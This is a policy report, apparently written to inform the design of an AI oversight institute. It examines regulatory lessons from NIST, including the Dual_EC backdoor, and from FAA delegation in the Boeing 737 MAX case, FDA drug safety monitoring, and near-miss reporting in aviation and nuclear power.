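The first row is cautious in one respect, because it compares the benefits to just 74 respondents with the whole cost of the programme. The last row extrapolates heavily. A sector qualified if it had at least ten respondents, according to a passage from the study quoted in Schneier (2019), *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*. The sectors included agriculture, construction and entertainment, so a few answers could represent a very large number of businesses. Security associations also helped recruit the respondents, who may have cared more about encryption than most companies did.

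All three figures depend on what would have happened without AES. Companies would presumably have kept older encryption for longer or adopted another algorithm, and in a survey they can only guess what that would have cost. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that he had no idea how to begin assessing the study's quality.

The studies are reasonable evidence that some NIST projects repaid their cost many times over, but weak evidence about NIST as a whole, because the agency picked the projects and had an interest in favorable results. An AI institute could make its estimates more credible by having outsiders choose the projects at random and by publishing the results of projects that failed.

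### Leaking roofs and selective publicity

Even if the benefits of NIST's work are large, few of the people who receive them know their source. A patient sees the hospital's treatment machine but not the national radiation standard behind it. Politicians can therefore postpone repairs at NIST without many voters noticing. In 2023 a National Academies committee found that about 63% of NIST's research facilities did not meet federal standards for building conditions, according to Federal News Network's *Leaky roofs, power outages are symptoms of deferred maintenance at NIST*. The maintenance backlog was $834 million. *Study Sounds Alarm on Decaying NIST Facilities* (Thomas, 2023) reported that the committee endorsed a plan to more than triple construction and maintenance spending for over a decade.

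When a new panel visited in September 2025, temporary cooling systems could not cope with the heat, and a flood kept the panel out of some laboratories. Precise measurements need stable temperature and humidity, so poor buildings had delayed calibrations and spoiled experiments. The National Academies also found unsafe floors, outdated instruments and some critical services that only one person could perform. Customers' fees are far too small to pay for the repairs.

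NIST also has little control over how companies use its results. In 1942 the Bureau tested Aquella, a waterproofing paint, on four walls and rated two of them "excellent" after one summer. By the following June it rated none excellent and one "poor". A year after that, a New York City board published the early report in full and approved the paint, without mentioning the later results. The Bureau had marked the report confidential and barred its use in advertising, but the paint's promoter had a copy. AI developers could cite an institute's tests just as selectively, especially if the institute examined an early version of a system that later changed.

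### A random-number generator with a possible trapdoor

NIST did more serious damage to its reputation with Dual_EC, a random-number generator it included in a 2006 standard. Software uses such generators to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict their output may be able to read the encrypted messages. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government communications and intercepts foreign ones, contributed the design.

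Dual_EC used two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a whole number is easy, but working backwards to find the number was thought to be infeasible. At each step the generator held a secret number s. It calculated sP to get its next secret number and sQ to get its output, using one coordinate of each point and dropping a few bits from the output. Now suppose someone knew a number d for which P = dQ. After guessing the missing bits, they could take the point sQ and calculate

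d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

That would give them the generator's next secret number, from which they could compute every later output. Whoever chose P and Q could have arranged to know d.

Cryptographers pointed out the possible trapdoor while the standard was still in development. They also found a slight bias in the output, which two public studies confirmed in early 2006, according to the cr.yp.to blog (2014). Fixing the bias would have made the trapdoor impractical to use. NIST instead added a method for generating other points, but it recommended the original ones and required them in products seeking its validation.

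The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's outside advisers, describes how Dual_EC came to be included in the standard. NIST's specialists had concentrated on the standard's other designs, which were closer to their expertise. The Defense Department was already using Dual_EC, and NIST thought a trapdoor unlikely. Its staff had asked whether they believed there was one, but later told the reviewers they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one at all.

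In 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, said that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to insert a backdoor into Dual_EC. NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC, but by then more than 50 validated products or components included it, and some versions of a widely used security library used it by default. The affair also cast doubt on other NIST standards that had nothing wrong with them. Losing trust was especially damaging for NIST because its standards spread beyond the government only if outsiders choose to use them.

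The advisers told NIST to hire more cryptographers, to make sure it could assess and reject the NSA's advice, and to hold open competitions where suitable. NIST removed Dual_EC from its draft standard in 2014 and finalised new procedures in March 2016, after two rounds of public comment. Later that year it invited cryptographers around the world to propose algorithms that could resist attack by quantum computers. Outside researchers broke two prominent candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, in 2022, before either became a standard. NIST published the first three post-quantum standards in August 2024.

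## Keeping technical judgement inside the agency

NIST let Dual_EC into its standard partly because its specialists knew less about that design than about the others. Any technical agency can have the same problem, because the people who best understand a new drug, aircraft or reactor usually work for the company that made it, and the company can pay them more. The four agencies try to hire and keep their own experts, but they also use outside expertise. The FAA does this the most, letting manufacturers' employees carry out many of its checks under a system called delegation.

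### Competing with industry for experts

The ordinary federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, and an experienced doctor or software engineer can often earn more in industry. Congress has given each agency some freedom from the usual rules.

| Agency | Pay and hiring | Laboratories and outside centres |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Since 2016, can pay scientific and technical staff up to the president's salary of $400,000 | Its own laboratories, including a toxicology centre in Arkansas |
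| FAA | Has had its own personnel system since 1996 | A technical centre in New Jersey and a research centre run by the non-profit MITRE |
| NRC | Hires outside the ordinary competitive system; a 2024 law made it easier to recruit specialists directly and pay them more | National laboratories and a research centre in Texas |
| NIST | Has used broad pay bands since 1988, so managers can reward good researchers without waiting for a promotion | Its own laboratories and joint institutes with universities |

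These powers help only if the agency has money for the salaries, which at the FDA comes partly from user fees. Those salaries rarely match the best private offers, so the work has to attract people. NIST offers two-year postdoctoral posts, which let young scientists and the institute try each other out. John Hall came to the Bureau of Standards as a postdoctoral researcher in 1961, stayed for more than forty years and shared the 2005 Nobel Prize in Physics for precise measurement with lasers. Few regulators can offer a career like that, but a laboratory lets their staff keep doing technical work instead of only reading about work done elsewhere.

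Advisory committees bring in experts who would never take a government job. The FDA asks panels of outside specialists to vote on difficult applications, but it does not have to follow their advice. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm even though none of its advisers had voted that the evidence showed the drug worked, and three of them resigned. The NRC has a standing committee of reactor safety experts, which Congress wrote into law in 1957. These panels can challenge an agency's reasoning in public, but they can't replace its staff, because they meet only occasionally and depend on the staff to prepare the evidence.

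The NRC also stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants. Each operating site normally has at least two, who work there full time and can walk into the control room unannounced. They learn how the plant usually runs, which makes it easier to notice when something has changed. But they may grow close to the people they inspect, so the NRC normally moves them within seven years.

### Staff numbers and staff losses

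In the mid-2000s the NRC expected a boom in reactor building. It grew from roughly 3,000 employees to about 4,000 by 2010, as companies applied to build more than two dozen reactors. Then natural gas became cheap, electricity demand stopped growing and the Fukushima accident made investors more cautious. Only two reactors from that wave of applications, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, have begun operating. The NRC shrank to fewer than 3,000 employees by the early 2020s, just before interest in new reactors returned.

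The NRC had hired for work that mostly never came, then let people go before the next round of applications. A new reviewer may need years to learn how a reactor behaves in an accident and how to judge a company's calculations. Keeping more people than the current workload requires is expensive, and the companies that pay the NRC's fees have good reason to object. But an agency that doesn't keep them may have too few experienced people when applications pick up again.

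The staff losses of 2025 and 2026 had more to do with politics than with workload. In March 2025 the health department announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 of its nearly 20,000 employees. The department said the cuts would spare drug reviewers and inspectors, but they removed many of the people who supported those staff, including laboratory scientists, and the FDA soon called some back. Nearly 200 people had left the NRC by late summer 2025, even as the president ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. NIST lost several hundred of its roughly 3,400 employees, many through early retirement and paid resignation offers. The National Academies found that some of NIST's critical services already depended on a single person, so losing even a small share of its staff could end a service.

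Aircraft certification depends on a small group within the FAA. According to Elias (2021), *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, the service responsible for it had about 1,350 people and a budget of about $260 million, and oversaw some 1,600 manufacturers. Its Seattle office, which mainly oversees Boeing's airliners, had about 40 people.

Experts who leave often join the companies they used to oversee. In a 2016 *BMJ* article, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced the careers of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 went on to work for or advise drug companies. People also move from industry to regulators. Ali Bahrami left a senior FAA post in 2013 for the aerospace industry's trade association, then returned in 2017 to run the FAA's safety organisation.

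These moves do not prove that anyone made a biased decision. A reviewer hoping for an industry job might go easy on companies, or might try to impress them by being rigorous. The cancer drug study did not test whether the reviewers who left had been more lenient than those who stayed. Drug companies are the obvious employers for people with this training, so an agency that banned such moves would probably find it harder to recruit.

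### How manufacturers came to act for the FAA

An airliner's manufacturer needs a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. By 2021 Boeing employees could do some of the FAA's work on all three.

Federal aviation agencies have used private individuals to examine aircraft since the 1920s. In the 1940s they set up formal programmes to appoint engineers and inspectors as designees. Many designees were employed and paid by manufacturers but answered to the government for the delegated work.

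In 2005, the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which gave this authority to companies and was fully in place by 2009. A company with an ODA sets up a unit of employees who check designs or aircraft on the FAA's behalf, following a manual the FAA has approved. Companies took over most of the choosing and managing of these employees. Legally, the employees act independently of their employer when they do the FAA's work, but the employer still decides their pay and promotion.

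The FAA argues that delegation frees government engineers from routine work to concentrate on new or dangerous features. Manufacturers' engineers also know their own products better than any outsider. Daniel Elwell, then the agency's deputy administrator, described to Congress how the work is divided (Elwell (2019), in *FAA Aviation Certification*). The FAA decides which safety rules apply, which parts of the design to examine itself and whether to issue the certificate. Most delegation happens in between, when FAA staff or the company's designees check whether the company's analyses and tests show that the design meets the rules.

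The FAA also keeps decisions about special rules for features that existing rules don't cover, and about whether an unusual design is as safe as one that follows the normal rules. It can take back a delegated task at any time.

### What the 94% figure counts

After the 737 MAX crashes, critics of delegation often cited a figure of 94%, but officials used it to measure different things. Elwell used it for the share of analysis and testing work that the FAA delegates. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes the Transportation Department's inspector general as saying that four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

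Both versions of the figure count tasks, and a test of a seat fitting may count as much as a test of the flight controls. The figure therefore doesn't mean that manufacturers made 94% of the important decisions, or that the FAA looked at only 6% of an aircraft. It also isn't a figure for the MAX. According to the House committee, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 tasks on that aircraft (32%). By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

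The FAA still did substantial work on the MAX. Elwell told Congress that its engineers and test pilots spent 110,000 hours on the aircraft over five years, roughly the full-time work of a dozen people. Neither the hours nor the percentages show whether the FAA kept the right tasks. It could safely delegate nearly everything if it kept the few checks that mattered most, but delegating even one of those could let a fatal error through.

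### How the 737 MAX's software changed

In 2011 Boeing decided to build a new version of the 737 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The new engines were too big for the old position under the low wings, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In some steep manoeuvres, the pilot would feel less resistance in the controls than FAA rules required.

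Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of Boeing's designees knew about the test, but the House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

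Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS seem unremarkable. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX, and Southwest had firm orders for 200 by 2017. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact". Boeing staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and a designee agreed.

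The most important change came in March 2016, two months after the first test flight. Boeing needed to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall, so two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. One of them, the chief project engineer, later told investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

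Within hours of that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, saying the system operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Some designees raised concerns inside Boeing. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight, another worried about faulty sensor readings and about the software repeatedly working against the pilot. Colleagues dismissed the concern, and the designee did not pass it on to the FAA. According to Elias, the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing in September 2016. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

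Boeing says it did not hide MCAS, and points out that its employees repeatedly mentioned the system to the FAA by name and called it new. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. Both accounts can be true, because FAA engineers knew that MCAS existed but did not have a clear account of how it had changed.

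### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia set off MCAS, software that pushes the plane's nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain's entry in the maintenance log did not mention that step. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

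The FAA ordered airlines to adopt a procedure for pilots to follow if this happened again. It also estimated that, without a software fix, MAX planes would crash about 15 times over the life of the fleet. The expected death rate was 2.68 per million flight hours, about 27 times the agency's limit. FAA staff judged that the new procedure would keep the risk acceptable until July 2019, while Boeing changed the software. In January they began reviewing how the agency had certified MCAS, and for the first time Boeing gave them the full details of how MCAS worked.

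On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard and bringing the total death toll to 346. Its sensor had wrongly shown the nose pointing up at about 75 degrees. Each time the pilots corrected MCAS, the software pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

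The investigation also found a simpler, less serious failure of delegation. A warning meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing found the fault in August 2017 and planned to wait until 2020 to fix it. A designee agreed to the delay, and nobody told the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. The law didn't treat the warning as necessary for safety, but it was part of the approved design, and checking that aircraft matched that design was the kind of work the FAA had delegated.

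### Two verdicts on delegation

The House committee's Democratic staff concluded from their investigation that excessive delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight, and blamed "regulatory capture". Eight months earlier, a committee of aviation experts appointed by the transportation secretary had called the certification system effective in its *Official Report* (Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, 2020). It recommended keeping delegation, but with company units fully independent when acting for the FAA.

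The expert committee relied heavily on the safety record. Deaths on American airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal 2019, and the FAA delegated work throughout. This is good evidence that a very safe system can include delegation. But both MAX crashes happened in fiscal 2019, and the figure excludes them because the airlines were foreign. The record also reflects better training, maintenance and air traffic control, so it cannot show how well delegated design checks worked.

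The two groups collected different evidence as well. The expert committee spent six months interviewing people from the FAA, Boeing and elsewhere, and described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory". All the experts it asked said that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer, and the committee reached the same conclusion largely on that basis. The House staff investigated for 18 months and obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records, including the emails about MCAS. Their account of what went wrong on the MAX is therefore much stronger. But they examined only Boeing's unit, so their findings do not show that delegation fails at other manufacturers.

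A 2016 survey by Boeing supports the House staff's concern about independence. Of the designees who answered, 39% had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a draft 2020 survey of FAA staff, 54% of respondents in aircraft certification thought the agency did not delegate appropriately.

Ending delegation would not have solved all the problems the investigators found, because government employees were directly involved in some of them. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, for example over lightning protection on the 787. The Senate Commerce Committee also found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions during the agency's review of the corrected MAX.

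In October 2018, the month of the Lion Air crash, Congress also passed a law directing the FAA to delegate more work and speed up certification. American airlines had gone almost a decade with only one passenger death in an accident, and many legislators saw the FAA's checks mainly as a source of delay.

### Noticing when a check is wrong

Delegation is safe only if the agency has enough skill of its own to notice when a delegated check is wrong. Suppose that designees get W checks wrong. The agency re-examines some of their work, and a share s of the wrong checks falls within what it re-examines. If its reviewers recognise a wrong check with probability d, the number that escape is

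E = W(1 − sd).

Suppose an agency delegates 1,000 checks and 10 of them are wrong. If it re-examines a random fifth and its reviewers recognise 80% of the errors in that sample, it will miss about 8.4 of the 10. If its staff know the technology well enough to pick a fifth that contains seven of the errors, it will miss only 4.4. But if they choose equally well and recognise only 20% of the errors, it will miss 8.6, slightly more than with random selection and good reviewers. Expertise therefore helps the agency both to choose which checks to re-examine and to recognise the errors in them.

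On the MAX, the FAA failed in choosing what to delegate. It handed review of the flight control computer to Boeing six months after the redesign had made MCAS more dangerous, because the people making that decision did not know enough about the change. Technical skill alone would not have given them the result of the 2012 simulator test, but an experienced flight controls engineer might have asked what would happen if one sensor failed, as a Boeing designee already had.

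The FAA was poorly placed to ask such questions. An international review of the MAX's certification urged the agency to check whether its Boeing office had enough expertise. In 2021 the inspector general found that the agency still struggled with limited engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). Delegation can make this worse, because government engineers who stop doing detailed checks gradually lose the experience they need to judge other people's. An AI institute that accepts developers' test results would risk losing expertise in the same way unless its staff regularly ran such tests themselves.

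### The 2020 law and the 2024 panel

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the terms, and repealed the 2018 targets for faster certification. Its main provisions, as Elias describes them, deal with several separate weaknesses:

- **Choice of designees:** From 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new member of a company's unit.
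- **Pressure:** A manager at an airliner manufacturer who harasses or threatens a designee, or interferes with their FAA work in other ways, breaks the law.
- **Disclosure:** Airliner manufacturers must tell the FAA about automated systems that affect the flight controls and about dangerous ways they could fail. A company that withholds such information faces fines of up to $1 million per violation.
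- **Pilot reactions:** The FAA may not delegate key safety assessments until it has reviewed the assumptions they make about how people will respond.
- **Movement between jobs:** FAA employees may not supervise oversight of a manufacturer they worked for in the past year. The law also limits how former inspectors and engineers can represent such companies before the agency.
- **Staff:** Congress authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical experts, and another $10 million a year for training.

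The disclosure rules address the MCAS failure most directly, because a designee no longer decides whether to tell the FAA about a dangerous system. The recruitment money, about a tenth of the certification service's annual budget, would be a useful increase if Congress also appropriated it.

The act also called for a panel of 24 experts to examine safety culture and delegation at airliner manufacturers. The FAA was supposed to set it up within 30 days but took about two years. When the panel reported in February 2024, it found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety. It also found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate against designees but had not removed the conflict of interest. Managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and about whom to send home when work was short.

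### Boeing's authority in 2026

The FAA took back the issuing of airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. Government inspectors then made the final check on each new aircraft. A panel still blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024 because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The aircraft was only a few months old, so the FAA must have issued its certificate. Neither a government inspector nor a company one can easily find a missing bolt behind a finished cabin wall during a final inspection.

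After that accident the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. It began to return authority to Boeing in September 2025, when the company and the agency started issuing airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks for some aircraft (FAA, 2025). On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the right to issue them for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) said that it and Boeing had found comparable production quality over eight months, and that its inspectors could now spend more time on earlier stages of production. By then the monthly limit had risen to 47, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

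Design approval is separate, and the FAA has kept more of that work. In August 2026, it certified a smaller version, the MAX-7, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It also required changes to the flight control software and the crew's warning system. In November, Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that Boeing still needed an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly line.

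The alternate weeks were a sensible trial because they let the FAA compare Boeing's checks with its own on similar aircraft before giving up the work. But matching results can mean that both sets of inspectors missed the same faults, and Boeing knew whose week it was. Now that Boeing issues all the certificates, the FAA could continue the comparison by taking back a few weeks a year without notice. It would need to keep inspectors who are practised at the job.

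## Learning from near misses when accidents are rare

Even skilled inspectors need a way to tell whether the industry they oversee is becoming more dangerous. Counting accidents works when they are common, but a safe industry has too few for the count to show much. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and drugs have therefore built systems for learning from near misses and other early signs of harm. When accidents are rare, these systems also give technical staff a steady supply of real cases to work on.

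### How little a clean record proves

Suppose every flight has the same small chance p of a fatal accident. The chance of n flights in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest accident rate that still fits a clean record is the p that makes this chance 5%. For large n, that is approximately

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An airline industry that completes 10 million flights in a year without a fatal accident can therefore conclude only that its rate is probably below one in 3.3 million. To show that the rate is below one in 50 million, it would need 15 such years in a row.

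Suppose the true rate is one fatal accident in 50 million flights, or one every five years on average, and the rate then doubles. The industry still has a 30% chance of getting through the next three years without a fatal accident. Even if an agency knew the old rate exactly and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need about 45 years of accident counts to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. In 2017, the year before the first 737 MAX crash, no commercial passenger jet anywhere in the world had a fatal accident.

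If near misses were 100 times as common as accidents and doubled along with them, the same test would take between five and six months. But one kind of near miss can become rarer while a different kind of accident becomes more likely, so an agency also has to work out which near misses predict accidents.

### Getting pilots to admit mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early after a misunderstanding and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

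The FAA started a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System with FAA money. NASA has no power over pilots, and it removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, and have had no other violation in the past five years, can usually avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way.

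Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report as well as a public-spirited one, and NASA has received more than two million reports. Since the late 1990s the FAA has added similar programmes with airlines and for its own controllers. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes an airline crew that landed on a taxiway in 2017 and reported it. The crew explained that they could see only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, which could have confused the next crew too.

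Voluntary reports are good at revealing hazards like this but poor at measuring them. The number of reports can rise because flying has become more dangerous or because people have become more willing to report. Reports of AI incidents would have the same problem.

### The airline safety team and the 83% fall

The FAA ended the 1980s with more than 400 safety recommendations from other bodies and a reputation for acting only after people had died. By the late 1990s, the remaining airline crashes had no common cause, so fixing the cause of one crash did little to prevent others. Peggy Gilligan, a senior FAA safety official, described this history in a speech that FlightGlobal reported.

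In 1997 the FAA and the aviation industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, aiming to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. Its members study accidents and incidents and agree on safety measures, which airlines then adopt voluntarily. About ten years later the FAA and the industry began pooling their data, and by 2018 this programme covered operators responsible for 99% of American airline flights. Pilots reported, for example, that terrain warning systems sometimes went off when there was no danger, so crews were starting to distrust them. Analysts worked out what caused the false warnings, the team developed two remedies, and pilots reported fewer such warnings.

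The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA's *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016) attributes the whole reduction to the team's approach in one passage, but also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities in another. The second explanation is more plausible. For example, an FAA rule made terrain warning systems compulsory on airliners, but the team had also recommended them, so the two contributions are hard to separate. There was also no comparable group of airlines without the team's measures. And because fatal accidents were already rare, even a percentage measured over ten years is imprecise.

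The team's next target was to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025.

### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. Nobody passed the warning to the operators of Three Mile Island, who had a reactor from the same company and made the same mistake in March 1979.

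That year the NRC began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how close real events came to damaging a reactor's core. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply while one of its two emergency generators is out of action. If the other generator has a 2% chance of failing, and the operators would then have a 5% chance of not restoring power in time, the probability of core damage is

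0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

The NRC's analysts do this with models that contain thousands of possible failures. They call an event a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. This lets the agency compare a broken pump at one plant with a fire at another and track the trend.

The method works only for problems that someone has found. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found acid damage that had been growing for years. The NRC later put the probability of core damage at about six in a thousand, which made the damage a significant precursor, but a count made in 2001 would have missed it.

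The companies that own reactors also check one another. After Three Mile Island, they realised that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so in December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes staff from other companies to each plant for a couple of weeks. INPO then rates the plant. Chief executives see the ratings at a private meeting, and a plant's rating affects its owner's insurance premiums. The reports are confidential, which encourages staff to be frank but also means the public can't judge whether INPO is too lenient.

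Peer pressure has not always been enough. INPO criticised management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plans were inadequate, and its top executives soon left. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC's backing.

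### Vioxx and the missing denominator

Drug companies must tell the FDA about serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning of them, and doctors and patients can also report directly. The reports help the FDA detect rare and striking effects, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy person. They help much less when a drug raises the rate of a common illness, because the FDA doesn't know how many people took the drug or how many of them would have fallen ill anyway.

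Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which went on sale in 1999, had this kind of side effect. In a trial of about 8,000 patients published in 2000, heart attacks were several times as common with Vioxx as with naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The finding did not appear on the drug's label until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then about 20 million Americans had taken it.

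David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues studied the records of 1.4 million patients at Kaiser Permanente, a large California health system. In 2005 they estimated that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The national figure was a rough extrapolation, but the study showed that ordinary medical records could provide the missing denominator, the number of people taking a drug.

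In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that could search the records of 100 million people by 2012. The system, called Sentinel, leaves the data with insurers and health systems. The FDA sends them a question in a standard format, and they run the search and return totals without patients' names. An early test involved Pradaxa, a drug that prevents blood clots. The FDA had received many reports of serious bleeding, but a search of insurance records showed that new users bled no more often than new users of warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors had probably reported so many cases because they were paying close attention to a new drug. Sentinel lets the FDA check such concerns quickly, but only after someone at the agency requests a search.

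### An investigator that cannot give orders

An agency may be slow to investigate when the findings could embarrass it. The FAA runs air traffic control, so its own mistakes can help cause a crash. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 to investigate accidents, but the board at first depended on the Transportation Department for administrative support. A 1974 law made it fully independent because Congress doubted that investigators could properly judge a department they were attached to.

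The NTSB can examine wreckage, demand records and question witnesses under oath. It then publishes its view of the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. The transportation secretary must answer a recommendation within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. Leaving the decision with the FAA is defensible because the FAA generally has to weigh a new rule's costs against its benefits, which frees the NTSB to concentrate on safety. However, it also allows the FAA to keep refusing for years.

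It did so over equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. The FAA requires aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast their position, but not to carry the ADS-B In receivers that display other aircraft's broadcasts. The NTSB has recommended requiring these receivers since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked for them on air tours in crowded areas. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) recounts that the FAA requested a meeting to discuss the idea, then decided it didn't need one. On 6 November 2024, the FAA repeated that its existing rules were adequate. Twelve weeks later, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington.

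### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was about to land on Runway 33 at Reagan National Airport. An Army Black Hawk was flying south along the Potomac River on a helicopter path called Route 4. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. He warned the helicopter's crew about the jet, and they twice said they could see it and would keep clear. Investigators think the crew were probably looking at a different aircraft. The jet and the helicopter collided, killing all 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter.

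A helicopter flying the route at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet, along the far bank of the river, could pass only about 75 feet below a jet approaching Runway 33, according to the NTSB (2025). Between January 2024 and January 2025, 260 of 523 helicopter flights along this part of the route exceeded the height limit at some point. The Black Hawk's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so its crew would have thought they were within the limit when they hit the jet at about 278 feet.

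Several databases already contained evidence of the danger.

| Source | Period | Close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 – October 2024 | 85 | Airlines and the shared data programme |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 – August 2023 | 26 | FAA air traffic staff and the shared data programme |
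| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013 – March 2024 | 90 | FAA air traffic staff and the shared data programme |
| NASA's reporting system | 1988 – 2024 | 33 | Anyone |
| Radar records of airline flights | October 2021 – December 2024 | 15,214 | FAA air traffic staff and the shared data programme |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 – February 2025 | 0 | The army |

The radar figure counts every time an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In many of these cases, the helicopter's pilot may have been watching the airliner and keeping a safe distance, as the rules allowed. The 85 cases in which the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically are much harder to dismiss.

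The absence of a collision in those years was weak evidence of safety. The airport had 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings over that period, so the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the collision rate at about one in 315,000. At roughly 290,000 a year, the clean record was compatible with an underlying rate of almost one collision a year.

An analyst could also have chosen a measure that made the airport look safe. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft gets too close. From 2020 to early 2025, it gave these instructions 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near Reagan National, compared with a national average of 21.7. But the system does not give them to an aircraft descending below 900 feet, so the rate could not include conflicts at the height where Route 4 crossed the approach to Runway 33.

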